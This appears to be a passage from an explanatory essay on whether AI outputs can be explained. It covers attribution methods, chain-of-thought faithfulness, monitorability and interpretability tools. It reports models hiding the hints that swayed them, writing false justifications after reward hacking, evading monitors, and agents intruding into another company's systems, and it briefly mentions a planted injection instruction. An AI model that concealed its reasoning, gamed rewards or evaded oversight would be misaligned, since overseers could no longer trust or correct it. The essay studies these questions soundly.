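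Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what one means by an explanation. Finding a second set of weights that fits the prediction doesn't show that the first is wrong, since attention might provide one of several possible explanations. They also objected that Jain and Wallace's search treated each weight as a free-standing number, detached from the parameters that compute it. A trained model computes its weights for every text with the same parameters, so weights adjusted by hand for one review may not belong to any model that training could produce.

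Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four alternative tests. In one, they gave the attention weights to a simple diagnostic network and measured how well it could do the task with them. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the replacement weights performed less reliably than the ones the model had learned. The learned weights therefore carried some information about which words were useful.

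Jain and Wallace established that a picture of attention weights is not, by itself, evidence that the highlighted words determined the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that the earlier experiments had not shown the weights to be uninformative. But their point about exclusivity doesn't help the claimant much, because she wants to know which sentence to contest and cannot learn that from several incompatible explanations of one flag.

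A more direct test is to remove words in order of their attention weight and see how soon the model's decision changes. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes such a test by Serrano and Smith, in which attention combined with gradients ranked the words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should care whether attention is faithful when other methods are designed specifically to score inputs.

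Later evidence from large language models is mixed on whether attention explains outputs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. In the cases with the strongest pressure to say the word, average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed, and average attention to the forbidden word was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. These weights would not have shown whether the model had obeyed. Attention determines where information can flow, but later layers may use that information in different ways.

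### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The two sentiment models with identical Shapley values are a simple example of a general problem. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied all methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

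Suppose a fraud model uses only the size of a claim. It gives a probability of fraud of 0.2 for a claim of zero, which serves as the baseline, and 0.6 for a claim of £5,000. With a single feature, completeness requires the score to be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A slightly smaller claim would have looked less suspicious if the probability rises steadily and is still rising at £5,000, but more suspicious if it peaks at £4,000 and is falling by then. The score is 0.4 in both cases, so a claimant can't use it to find out whether claiming slightly less would have looked less suspicious.

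Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same construction works with any number of features. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has exactly both, because its behaviour further away can be adjusted to produce that score. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the class of possible models can combine the chosen behaviour nearby with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

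The theorem concerns a user who reads the scores and decides which of two behaviours the model has, for example rising or falling. Specificity is the user's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of recognising the second. The theorem's bound is specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity. Someone who tosses a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 on both, so no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing.

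This result describes the worst case, which trained models might avoid. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well explanation methods could be used to determine whether raising a feature raises the output, and whether the output responds to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about language models.

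If the model is linear, all of these methods still recover its behaviour exactly. A plain gradient also correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change. A user with a specific question can answer it by running the model on altered inputs. In one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, the question is whether changing any of ten features by 5 per cent affects the output. Roughly 20,000 runs detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false positives, provided the output cannot change faster than the features do. Testing words often takes far fewer runs. For example, a single run with "good" deleted shows what the sentiment model would do without it.

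Another approach is to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when one group of features is correlated, scores for individual features cannot represent even some very simple functions, but scores for whole groups can. In the review, this would mean scoring "not good" as one unit. Finding the right groups is difficult, because a text of twenty words has over a million possible groups.

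The theorem does not apply to some large language models, but that is no reason to trust their scores. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer sends a token to a few of many smaller networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, this selection changes abruptly and repeatedly, and the gradient does not capture those changes. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen (2026) applied the method to one such model with 200 steps along the path. The sum of the scores typically differed from the true change in output by 47 per cent, or by 17 per cent with the selection held fixed, so the method is not complete on this model and the theorem does not apply. The scores still ranked tokens usefully, since deleting tokens in that order worked better than random orders for 91 per cent of the output tokens tested.

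### When the output is a long text

A sentiment model produces one number, but a chatbot produces hundreds of tokens, each of which becomes part of the input for the next. Someone who asks which input words explain a chatbot's output therefore has to specify whether they mean one token, a passage or the whole response.

Giang Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If we explain "noir" by scoring every earlier token, much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because the words the model has just written strongly constrain what can follow. If we score only the words of the request, the credit goes to "black". Both results come from applying integrated gradients to the same model, and each is correct for the question it addresses. A third option is to explain the whole French sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens.

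Giang Nguyen gave the mixture-of-experts model 120 factual questions and explained its short answers. When any token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier words received 29 per cent of it and the question received 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. Restricting the scores to the prompt also changed the order of the prompt's tokens, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. The ranking even changed depending on whether the explanation was of a token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability.

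Giang Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to read the first kind of result as though it were the second. Suppose the insurer's model summarises a claim letter and mentions a burglary that the letter never reported. An attribution over all earlier tokens gives most of the credit to the words just before "burglary" in the summary, so an engineer might conclude that the letter had nothing to do with the error. A second attribution, which holds the summary so far fixed and scores only the tokens in the letter, might point to a sentence about a broken window. An engineer who saw only the first result might try to change how the model generates text instead of examining how it processes the letter.

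Longer inputs also require more computation. Erasure requires one run per word or sentence, and exact Shapley values for a document of 98 sentences would require about 3 × 10²⁹ runs. Practical methods therefore score larger pieces of text and take samples. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

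### Finding the passage that mattered

Many chatbots search the web or a company's files and add the passages they find to the model's input. Input attribution can then trace a statement in the answer to one of those passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) built *ContextCite* to do this. It works much like LIME, but with sentences in place of words.

ContextCite first records the answer and picks a statement to explain. It then makes copies of the supplied text, leaving out each sentence with a probability of one half. For each copy, it computes the probability *p* that the model would still write the original statement, without letting the model write a new one. It converts *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which suits a weighted sum better because it has no upper or lower limit. Finally, it fits one weight per sentence with a technique called LASSO, which sets most weights to zero, and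 uses the remaining weights as the scores.

Forcing most weights to zero is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also saves a lot of computation. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. About a quarter of the copies omit both sentences in any given pair, so the method can detect a fact that appears twice, which erasure misses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. They measured how far the probability of the statement fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and whether the scores could predict the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives, including erasure. Average attention weights came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini,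 so a user would need to test attention on a given model before relying on it.

The scores also had practical uses. When an attacker planted an instruction in the supplied text, such as an order to ignore everything else, ContextCite ranked that instruction as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time. The model judged more accurately whether its own answers were right when given only the top-scoring sentences than when given the whole context.

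ContextCite and both of its tests rely on removal. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that removal can miss a passage's support for an answer. If the model learned a fact in training, it can output the fact with or without the passage, so the passage gets a score near zero even though it fully supports the answer. A low score may therefore mean that the passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned what was in it.

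In a controlled experiment, they gave models multiple-choice questions on computer security, each with six relevant passages. They then trained copies of the models on the documents behind three of the six and compared how the passages ranked by score before and after training. For the four methods they tested, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. They also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had learned from, but the best result was 0.52, and guessing gives 0.50.

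Trinh and colleagues measure the necessity and sufficiency of passages by their effect on the model's accuracy, expressed as a share of the accuracy gained by having all the passages rather than none. Keeping only the three passages that the TracLLM method ranked highest for Qwen3-32B recovered 100 per cent of this gain. Removing those three lost only 44 per cent of it, because the other passages contained much of the same information. High-scoring passages can therefore be enough for a correct answer without being needed for it.

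Trinh and colleagues describe the low scores for known facts as unfaithful, which seems too strong. If the model would have written the same answer without the passage, a low score correctly indicates that the passage made no difference. The score becomes misleading when someone treats it as a measure of whether the passage supports the answer.

### Support and cause

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use an established distinction between corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to write it. The footnote-style citations in chatbot answers are normally corroborative. Developers train or prompt models to produce them, and researchers grade them by whether the cited passage supports the statement.

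Suppose a customer asks her insurer's chatbot whether her policy covers burst pipes, and it answers "Yes, up to £10,000." The chatbot's search found a page that gives this limit for storm damage, and the model wrongly applied it to burst pipes. No page supports the answer, so a corroborative method finds nothing to cite. A contributive method points to the storm-damage page, which an engineer needs to understand the error. In another case, the cited page does give £10,000 for burst pipes, but the model had learned the standard policy wording in training and would have given the same answer without the page, so the page supports the answer but didn't cause it.

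Support matters more to the customer, who can rely on the limit stated on the page however the model arrived at the figure, as long as the page is current and applies to her policy. Cause matters more to someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot's next answer, because a chatbot that answers from memory and attaches a suitable page afterwards will keep giving the old limit when the insurer changes the document. A person can test support by comparing the passage with the answer, but to test cause they must remove or alter the passage and run the model again.

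Asking the model what it used would be simpler, but its report may be incomplete. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested this with questions in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion influenced their answers, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged it only 1 to 31 per cent of the time.

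## Can a language model explain its own answer?

If she could question the insurer's model, the claimant with the flooded kitchen would probably ask why it had flagged her, rather than delete sentences from her letter and run the model again. A chatbot nearly always replies to such a question, usually with a tidy paragraph of reasons, and many newer models also write pages of reasoning before they answer anything. How much to trust either text depends partly on whether the model wrote it before or after the answer.

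### Before the answer or after it

An explanation that follows the answer cannot have influenced it. When someone types "Why?" after the model's "yes", the model generates the explanation as it does any other text, with the letter and the "yes" as input. The model can still access activations from the earlier computation through attention, so the explanation could in principle be accurate, but nothing in the procedure requires it to be.

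Models can even explain answers they never gave. For *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) needed worked examples with explanations to put into prompts. When a model got a question wrong, they gave it the correct answer and had it write a step-by-step explanation of that answer. This is a sensible way to make examples, but it also means that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the model reached its answer by those steps.

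A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so the chain can change the answer. People first got models to write one by adding "think step by step" to a prompt, and since 2024 companies have also trained "reasoning models" to do it by default. But the chain doesn't always affect the answer. If the insurer's model would output "yes" with or without its three paragraphs about the policy's start date, those paragraphs had no more effect on the "yes" than an explanation written afterwards.

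Training pushes both kinds of text towards plausibility. A model learns to explain by imitating explanations that people wrote, which is why Claude described carrying the 1 in a sum it had done another way. Later training rewards what raters prefer. Since raters can't see the model's activations, they will tend to choose a clear but invented explanation over a clumsy but faithful one.

Developers train chains of thought mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts, including their reasoning, more probable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that this process searches for chains that help the model reach a good answer. It also describes the chain as a private space where training does not penalize anything the model writes.

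The reward favours useful text, which is an advantage over text that only has to please a rater, but it does not favour complete text. If a leaked answer key determines the model's answer, the reward is the same whether or not the chain mentions the key. The chain also stays private only if the developer keeps graders from reading it. Once a grader reads it, training starts to reward chains that look good to the grader. This seems to happen in practice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a document Anthropic published in August 2026, the blogger thezvi complains in a heading that chains were exposed to grading pressure "Quite a Lot". According to OpenAI, a developer who never grades the chain can still put pressure on it indirectly, for instance by limiting its length.

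### Planting a hint

Researchers can't observe a model's real reasons, but they can supply a reason themselves. In a hint test, they ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the cue very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their cues included worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) and a remark that the user thought a certain answer was correct. Such cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points across 13 tasks, and in their chains of thought the models defended the wrong answers on their merits. In one question, the model had to judge whether a sentence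 about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, the model wrote that this is part of football, but with the cue it wrote that the phrase was uncommon in football and probably came from another sport. The researchers read 426 explanations for cue-driven answers and found one that mentioned the cue.

Those models had no special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) repeated the test on two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, using six kinds of hint. In four of them, a professor suggested the answer, the model had apparently chosen it before, a visual mark stood beside it, or it appeared in the question's metadata. In the other two, which were more troubling, the prompt contained either the code that would grade the answer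 or a message that gave the model the answer through unauthorised access to a system.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so some switches would have happened without any hint, and Chen and colleagues corrected for this. Suppose that on 100 questions with four options, the model switches to the hinted option in 30 and to one of the other two options in 10, or about five for each. About five of the 30 switches to the hinted option are probably also due to chance. If five of the 30 chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 5 out of 25, or 20 per cent, instead of 5 out of 30, or 17 per cent.

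On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For the two troubling kinds of hint, the averages fell to 20 and 29 per cent. Omissions were also more common on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to exploit the hints on more than 99 per cent of prompts, yet in five of six settings its chains mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. The chains often contained false justifications for the wrong answers instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A false justification is worse than an omission because a reader who checks the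 chain may accept it.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, states that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview gives no rate to compare with Chen and colleagues' figures.

### What a missing mention proves

A rate of 25 per cent measures only whether chains mention one planted influence at a time. A chain that omits the hint counts as unfaithful whatever else it gets right, so the rate does not mean that 75 per cent of what the chains contain is false. Suppose a note in the claimant's file reads "previous handler suspects staged flood". The model's chain never mentions the note but reaches "yes" by dwelling on the start date, the cost of the boiler and the lack of photographs. The note may have worked by steering the chain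 towards suspicious details. The chain would then describe the later steps accurately but leave out what prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava made a similar argument at the ACL conference in July 2026. According to Exame, they showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a fair correction to how people quote the hint test, but it offers little reassurance to a claimant who wants to challenge the note.

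Researchers also have no agreed measure of how faithful an explanation is. Dhaini and colleagues used two recent faithfulness metrics to rank explanations that models wrote after answering, and found that the metrics can disagree substantially. Choosing the highest-scoring explanations improved later answers slightly on average but made them worse on some tasks.

The hint test can also miss influences that nobody planted. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model declined and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention that this might be a test, but a method that translates the model's activations into English produced phrases such as "safety evaluation context". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that this method detected recognition of a test more than 5 per cent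 of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while written recognition stayed near zero in most of them. If the translations are right, the model's ethical reasons may have been sincere but left out its recognition of a test, which mattered most to the testers.

### Training models to admit more

Since training produces the omissions, it might also remove them. Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model on hard problems, where a chain of thought helps, would make its chain of thought more faithful without being trained for directly. Faithfulness rose quickly at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one.

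Training a model directly to acknowledge what influenced its answer works better. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on chains of thought that openly acknowledged the influence of a cue, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded exploiting such cues. Afterwards, 6 per cent of its responses exploited a cue without admitting it, compared with 88 per cent for a model that had skipped the first stage. The model still exploited the cues, but it had learned to say so, which allows a supervisor to see the cheating and act on it.

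OpenAI has tried having a model answer as usual and then write a separate report, called a confession, on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so admitting a violation does not lower the score for the answer. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that, in tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average.

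Both methods require someone to check whether the model's admission is true. This is feasible for a planted cue or a broken instruction. But there is no known correct answer to the ordinary question of why the insurer's model preferred "yes", so a grader would have to judge the explanation by how convincing it looks. Training on those judgments would again reward the model for convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

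### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

In mid-2025 two groups published papers with apparently opposite messages, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, co-authored both. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding why a model gave an answer. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. They hold that this is a mistake, and collected examples of chains that omit cues that influenced the answer, or that contain an error which the final answer corrects without mention. They also argued that because a model computes many things in parallel across its layers, a text that lists one step after another will usually leave out some of what mattered. They advised people in medicine, law and similar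 fields to rely on a chain only after testing whether its steps affect the answer.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accepted that chains of thought are imperfect but recommended reading them anyway, to catch a model that is planning something harmful. Their grounds were that models must write out their reasoning on sufficiently hard tasks and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

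The second reason follows from how the standard model works. A result computed in layer 40 can feed into layer 41 but not back into layer 3. To send it through the early layers again, the model must write it down as a token and start the next round. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 60 layers and needs ten of them for each step of a calculation. It can then do six steps in a row before it must write something. For a problem with 15 steps, each of which depends on the last, it must write at least two intermediate results in some form, though the rest of the chain may play no part in the calculation.

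METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to work something out before a hint revealed the answer. The chains then almost always showed the working. Chen and colleagues' hints needed no working, which largely explains how the chains could leave them out.

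The papers by Barez and Korbak conflict less than their titles suggest, because an incomplete text can still be good evidence. Suppose a coding model cheats in 10 per cent of its tasks. Its chain of thought admits this in 60 per cent of the tasks where it cheats, and appears to admit cheating in 1 per cent of the tasks where it does not. When a supervisor reads an apparent admission, the probability of cheating rises from 10 per cent to 87 per cent, so the chain is very good as an alarm. When she finds none, the probability falls only to about 4 per cent, so the lack of an admission is poor evidence that the model did not cheat.

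In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Investigators used the agents' chains of thought to piece together what had happened, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, that the chains were one of the only ways to do so.

Unlike these investigators, the claimant has one flag and wants to know its actual cause. Barez and colleagues are right for her purpose, because a text that usually omits the cause doesn't meet her need, however useful it is across thousands of cases.

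### Measuring monitorability

Korbak and colleagues had urged developers to measure how much a reader can learn from their models' chains and to publish the results. OpenAI did this in December 2025. It defined monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict properties of interest in a model's behaviour. The monitor may see the chain, the actions, the answer or all of them. OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

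- Intervention tests extend the hint test. Researchers change something in the model's environment and check whether the monitor can tell that this altered the behaviour.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that works only with certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
- Outcome tests use a property that researchers can measure independently, for example whether a program passed its checks by cheating. The monitor has to predict it from what it reads.

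A monitor could catch every offence by flagging everything. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues that reports these results, therefore proposes a new metric, labelled g-mean² in its charts. In its basic form, the metric is the share of offences the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

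In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that wrote longer chains were easier to monitor, as one would expect if more of the computation passes through the text. Monitoring worked less well on some tests, notably Scruples, where the model may bend its judgement to please the user and the chains showed little sign of it. OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found no material decline in monitorability, but cautioned that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might differ.

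Model size seems to matter more. OpenAI trained a family of models that spanned a hundredfold range of computation and compared them at equal ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who chose the smaller model would use more computation and might lose a little ability, a trade-off that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Each model was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. OpenAI has since released datasets and code, except for private data, and has added results to the published documentation of models going back to o3.

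In a later test, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's documentation doesn't include the number of records or a reason for the worse result. The institute points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots. The chains of thought may instead have supplied innocent-sounding reasons for actions that looked suspicious by themselves. If so, this is the harm that Jacovi and Goldberg feared from plausible but unfaithful explanations, except that the explanations misled a model instead of a person.

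Exame also mentions experiments at the ICML conference in which reading the chain of thought revealed problems that the actions alone did not. One simulation therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's broader results, but it does show that more text doesn't always help a monitor.

### Computation that leaves the text

In its safety overview of 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra leaves more incriminating information out of its chain of thought and is better able to control what the chain contains. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in code inside ordinary text, and it suspects that the risk is largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The AI Security Institute's independent review also found Astra's reasoning more opaque than that of earlier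 models, according to The Stack.

OpenAI maintains that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitors that raise the flags read chains of thought, a model whose chains reveal less would receive fewer flags even without behaving better. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

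A dispute about Astra's design arose the same week. In a standard model, tokens pass once through the stack of layers before the model writes the next token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, they pass through the same block of layers several times. The block's output is fed back in as numbers, and the model writes no text between passes. A model with *L* layers that runs a block of *k* of them *r* times has an effective depth of *L* + (*r* − 1)*k*. With 60 layers and a block of 20 that runs four times, the effective depth is 120.

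At ten layers per step, that model can do 12 steps of a calculation before it has to write anything down, compared with six for the standard model. For the 15-step problem, it has to write down only one intermediate result instead of two. With enough loops, it would not have to write down any. The guarantee behind Korbak and colleagues' second ground therefore weakens with each extra loop, even if the model's written chains look as full as before. Developers still have a strong incentive to use the technique. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

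Outsiders know little about Astra itself. The technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in part of the model. Kahn writes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues criticised the report as alarmist and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the looped architecture to keep the reasoning legible. This seems to confirm some looping, but OpenAI has not said how much, and Pachocki promised more details later. The safety overview does not mention the architecture. OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor, but nobody outside the company can say whether recurrent depth is a reason.

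Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. Several experts who criticised OpenAI worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

Anthropic's experience fits Pachocki's expectation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought. He doesn't attribute this to looping. A larger or better-trained model may fit more steps into one pass, as OpenAI suggested in 2025 when it discussed the effect of size. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so the concern isn't limited to the selected organisations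 that have access to Mythos.

As models improve, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning. A task that required a chain of thought in 2025 may not require one now, so evidence that an older model's chains of thought were informative doesn't carry over to its successor.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

Most users never see the chains that these studies examine. OpenAI has shown summaries in place of the raw text since its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Google and Anthropic moved to summaries in May 2025, with Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. One motive is commercial, because hidden reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train a cheaper model on a leading model's output, as Kahn notes. Exame reports that in late 2026 OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute, an official tester, to process full chains only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said that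 this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Open-weight models are the main exception. Anyone who runs one on their own computers can read every token it generates, including the reasoning, whatever a company's app displays. When OpenAI needed outside models with full chains of thought for its comparison in December 2025, it used two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2 Thinking, along with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

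Summarising a chain of thought creates another chance for a reason to be left out. If the chain mentions a decisive hint 25 per cent of the time and the summary keeps 60 per cent of those mentions, the user learns of the hint 15 per cent of the time. When the hint is missing, she can't tell whether the chain or the summary left it out.

A model's answers to follow-up questions are a limited guide to how it reached its original answer. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" and gave the results to monitors. The monitors improved most when they could read the reasoning the model wrote before its follow-up answer, and less when they saw only the answer. OpenAI concluded that models are not forthcoming with users. A customer who asks a chatbot to explain itself gets the follow-up answer and, at most, a summary of the reasoning behind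 it.

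## Can the computation inside a model be read?

An engineer who runs the insurer's model on her own computers can record its activations while it processes the claimant's letter, rather than rely on what the model writes about itself. This gives her thousands of unlabelled numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers have developed several ways to work out what these numbers represent, and they have tested some of these methods by planting a secret in a model and seeing who could find it.

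### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Suppose the engineer wants to know whether the model registers that a policy is new. She takes 2,000 old claim letters, marks each as coming from a new or an established policy, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations at one layer for the last token. She then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

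*p*(new policy) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is high for new policies and low for the others. Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ converts the total into a probability. With only three activations, *h* = (0.8, −1.0, 0.5), *w* = (2, −1, 0) and *b* = −1 would give a total of 1.6 and a probability of 0.83. The language model's own weights stay as they were.

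If the probe does well on letters it was not trained on, the activations contain information that correlates with the age of the policy. This doesn't show that the model uses the information when it scores "yes" and "no". A model trained on vast amounts of text represents many facts about a letter, and most of them may have no effect on a particular answer. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that new customers tend to write, such as a sentence about when their cover began.

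*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, shows how information can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. The researchers gave a Claude model short passages whose language was obvious but never named. They could read the language's name from the activations about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in a foreign language. They then overwrote "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

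The model must represent Spanish somewhere in order to write it, but it continued the passage without relying on the representation that the researchers were reading. A probe that found "Spanish" there would have been accurate, but its finding would not have explained why the model continued in Spanish.

Another drawback of probes is that someone has to decide in advance what to look for. If the insurer's model reacts to spelling mistakes, the engineer will find out only if she thinks to train a probe for spelling.

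### Three features in two dimensions

She might instead examine the model's neurons, the individual units in its layers, to see what each one responds to. This usually fails because each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one likely reason. In superposition, a model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons.

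A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its activations are a pair of numbers, which we can draw as an arrow on a sheet of paper. Suppose it has to represent three features of a claim and gives each its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

- new policy: (1, 0)
- water damage: (−0.5, 0.87)
- missing receipts: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If only "new policy" is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Many networks set negative numbers to zero at this point, which leaves 1, 0 and 0, so only "new policy" is read as active, at full strength.

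If the letter concerns water damage under a new policy, the two arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the cut changes the −1 to 0. The right features show up, but each at only half its strength. If all three features are active, the arrows cancel out and all three readings are 0.

Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three features is active on 1 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, about one in a hundred of the tokens with any active feature has more than one. If each is active on 20 per cent, the share is about one in five. Most concepts are rare in ordinary text. A model with thousands of neurons per layer also has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles, so features stored along them interfere much less than these three do.

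This is efficient, but it makes the model harder for the engineer to read. If she sees −0.5 on the first neuron, she can't tell whether the letter mentions water damage or missing receipts. She needs to know the directions, and she has no list of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the directions from the activations alone. It has many more units than the layer it analyses, so that each feature can have a unit to itself. One part, the encoder, turns the activations *h* into a long list of feature strengths *f*, none of them negative. The other part, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to give *ĥ*, a reconstruction of *h*. Training adjusts both parts over millions of recorded activations to minimise

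*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, so it penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The second adds up the strengths of all the features, so it penalises using many of them at once, and λ sets how large this penalty is. Designers also have to keep the directions at a fixed length, or account for their length in the penalty. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

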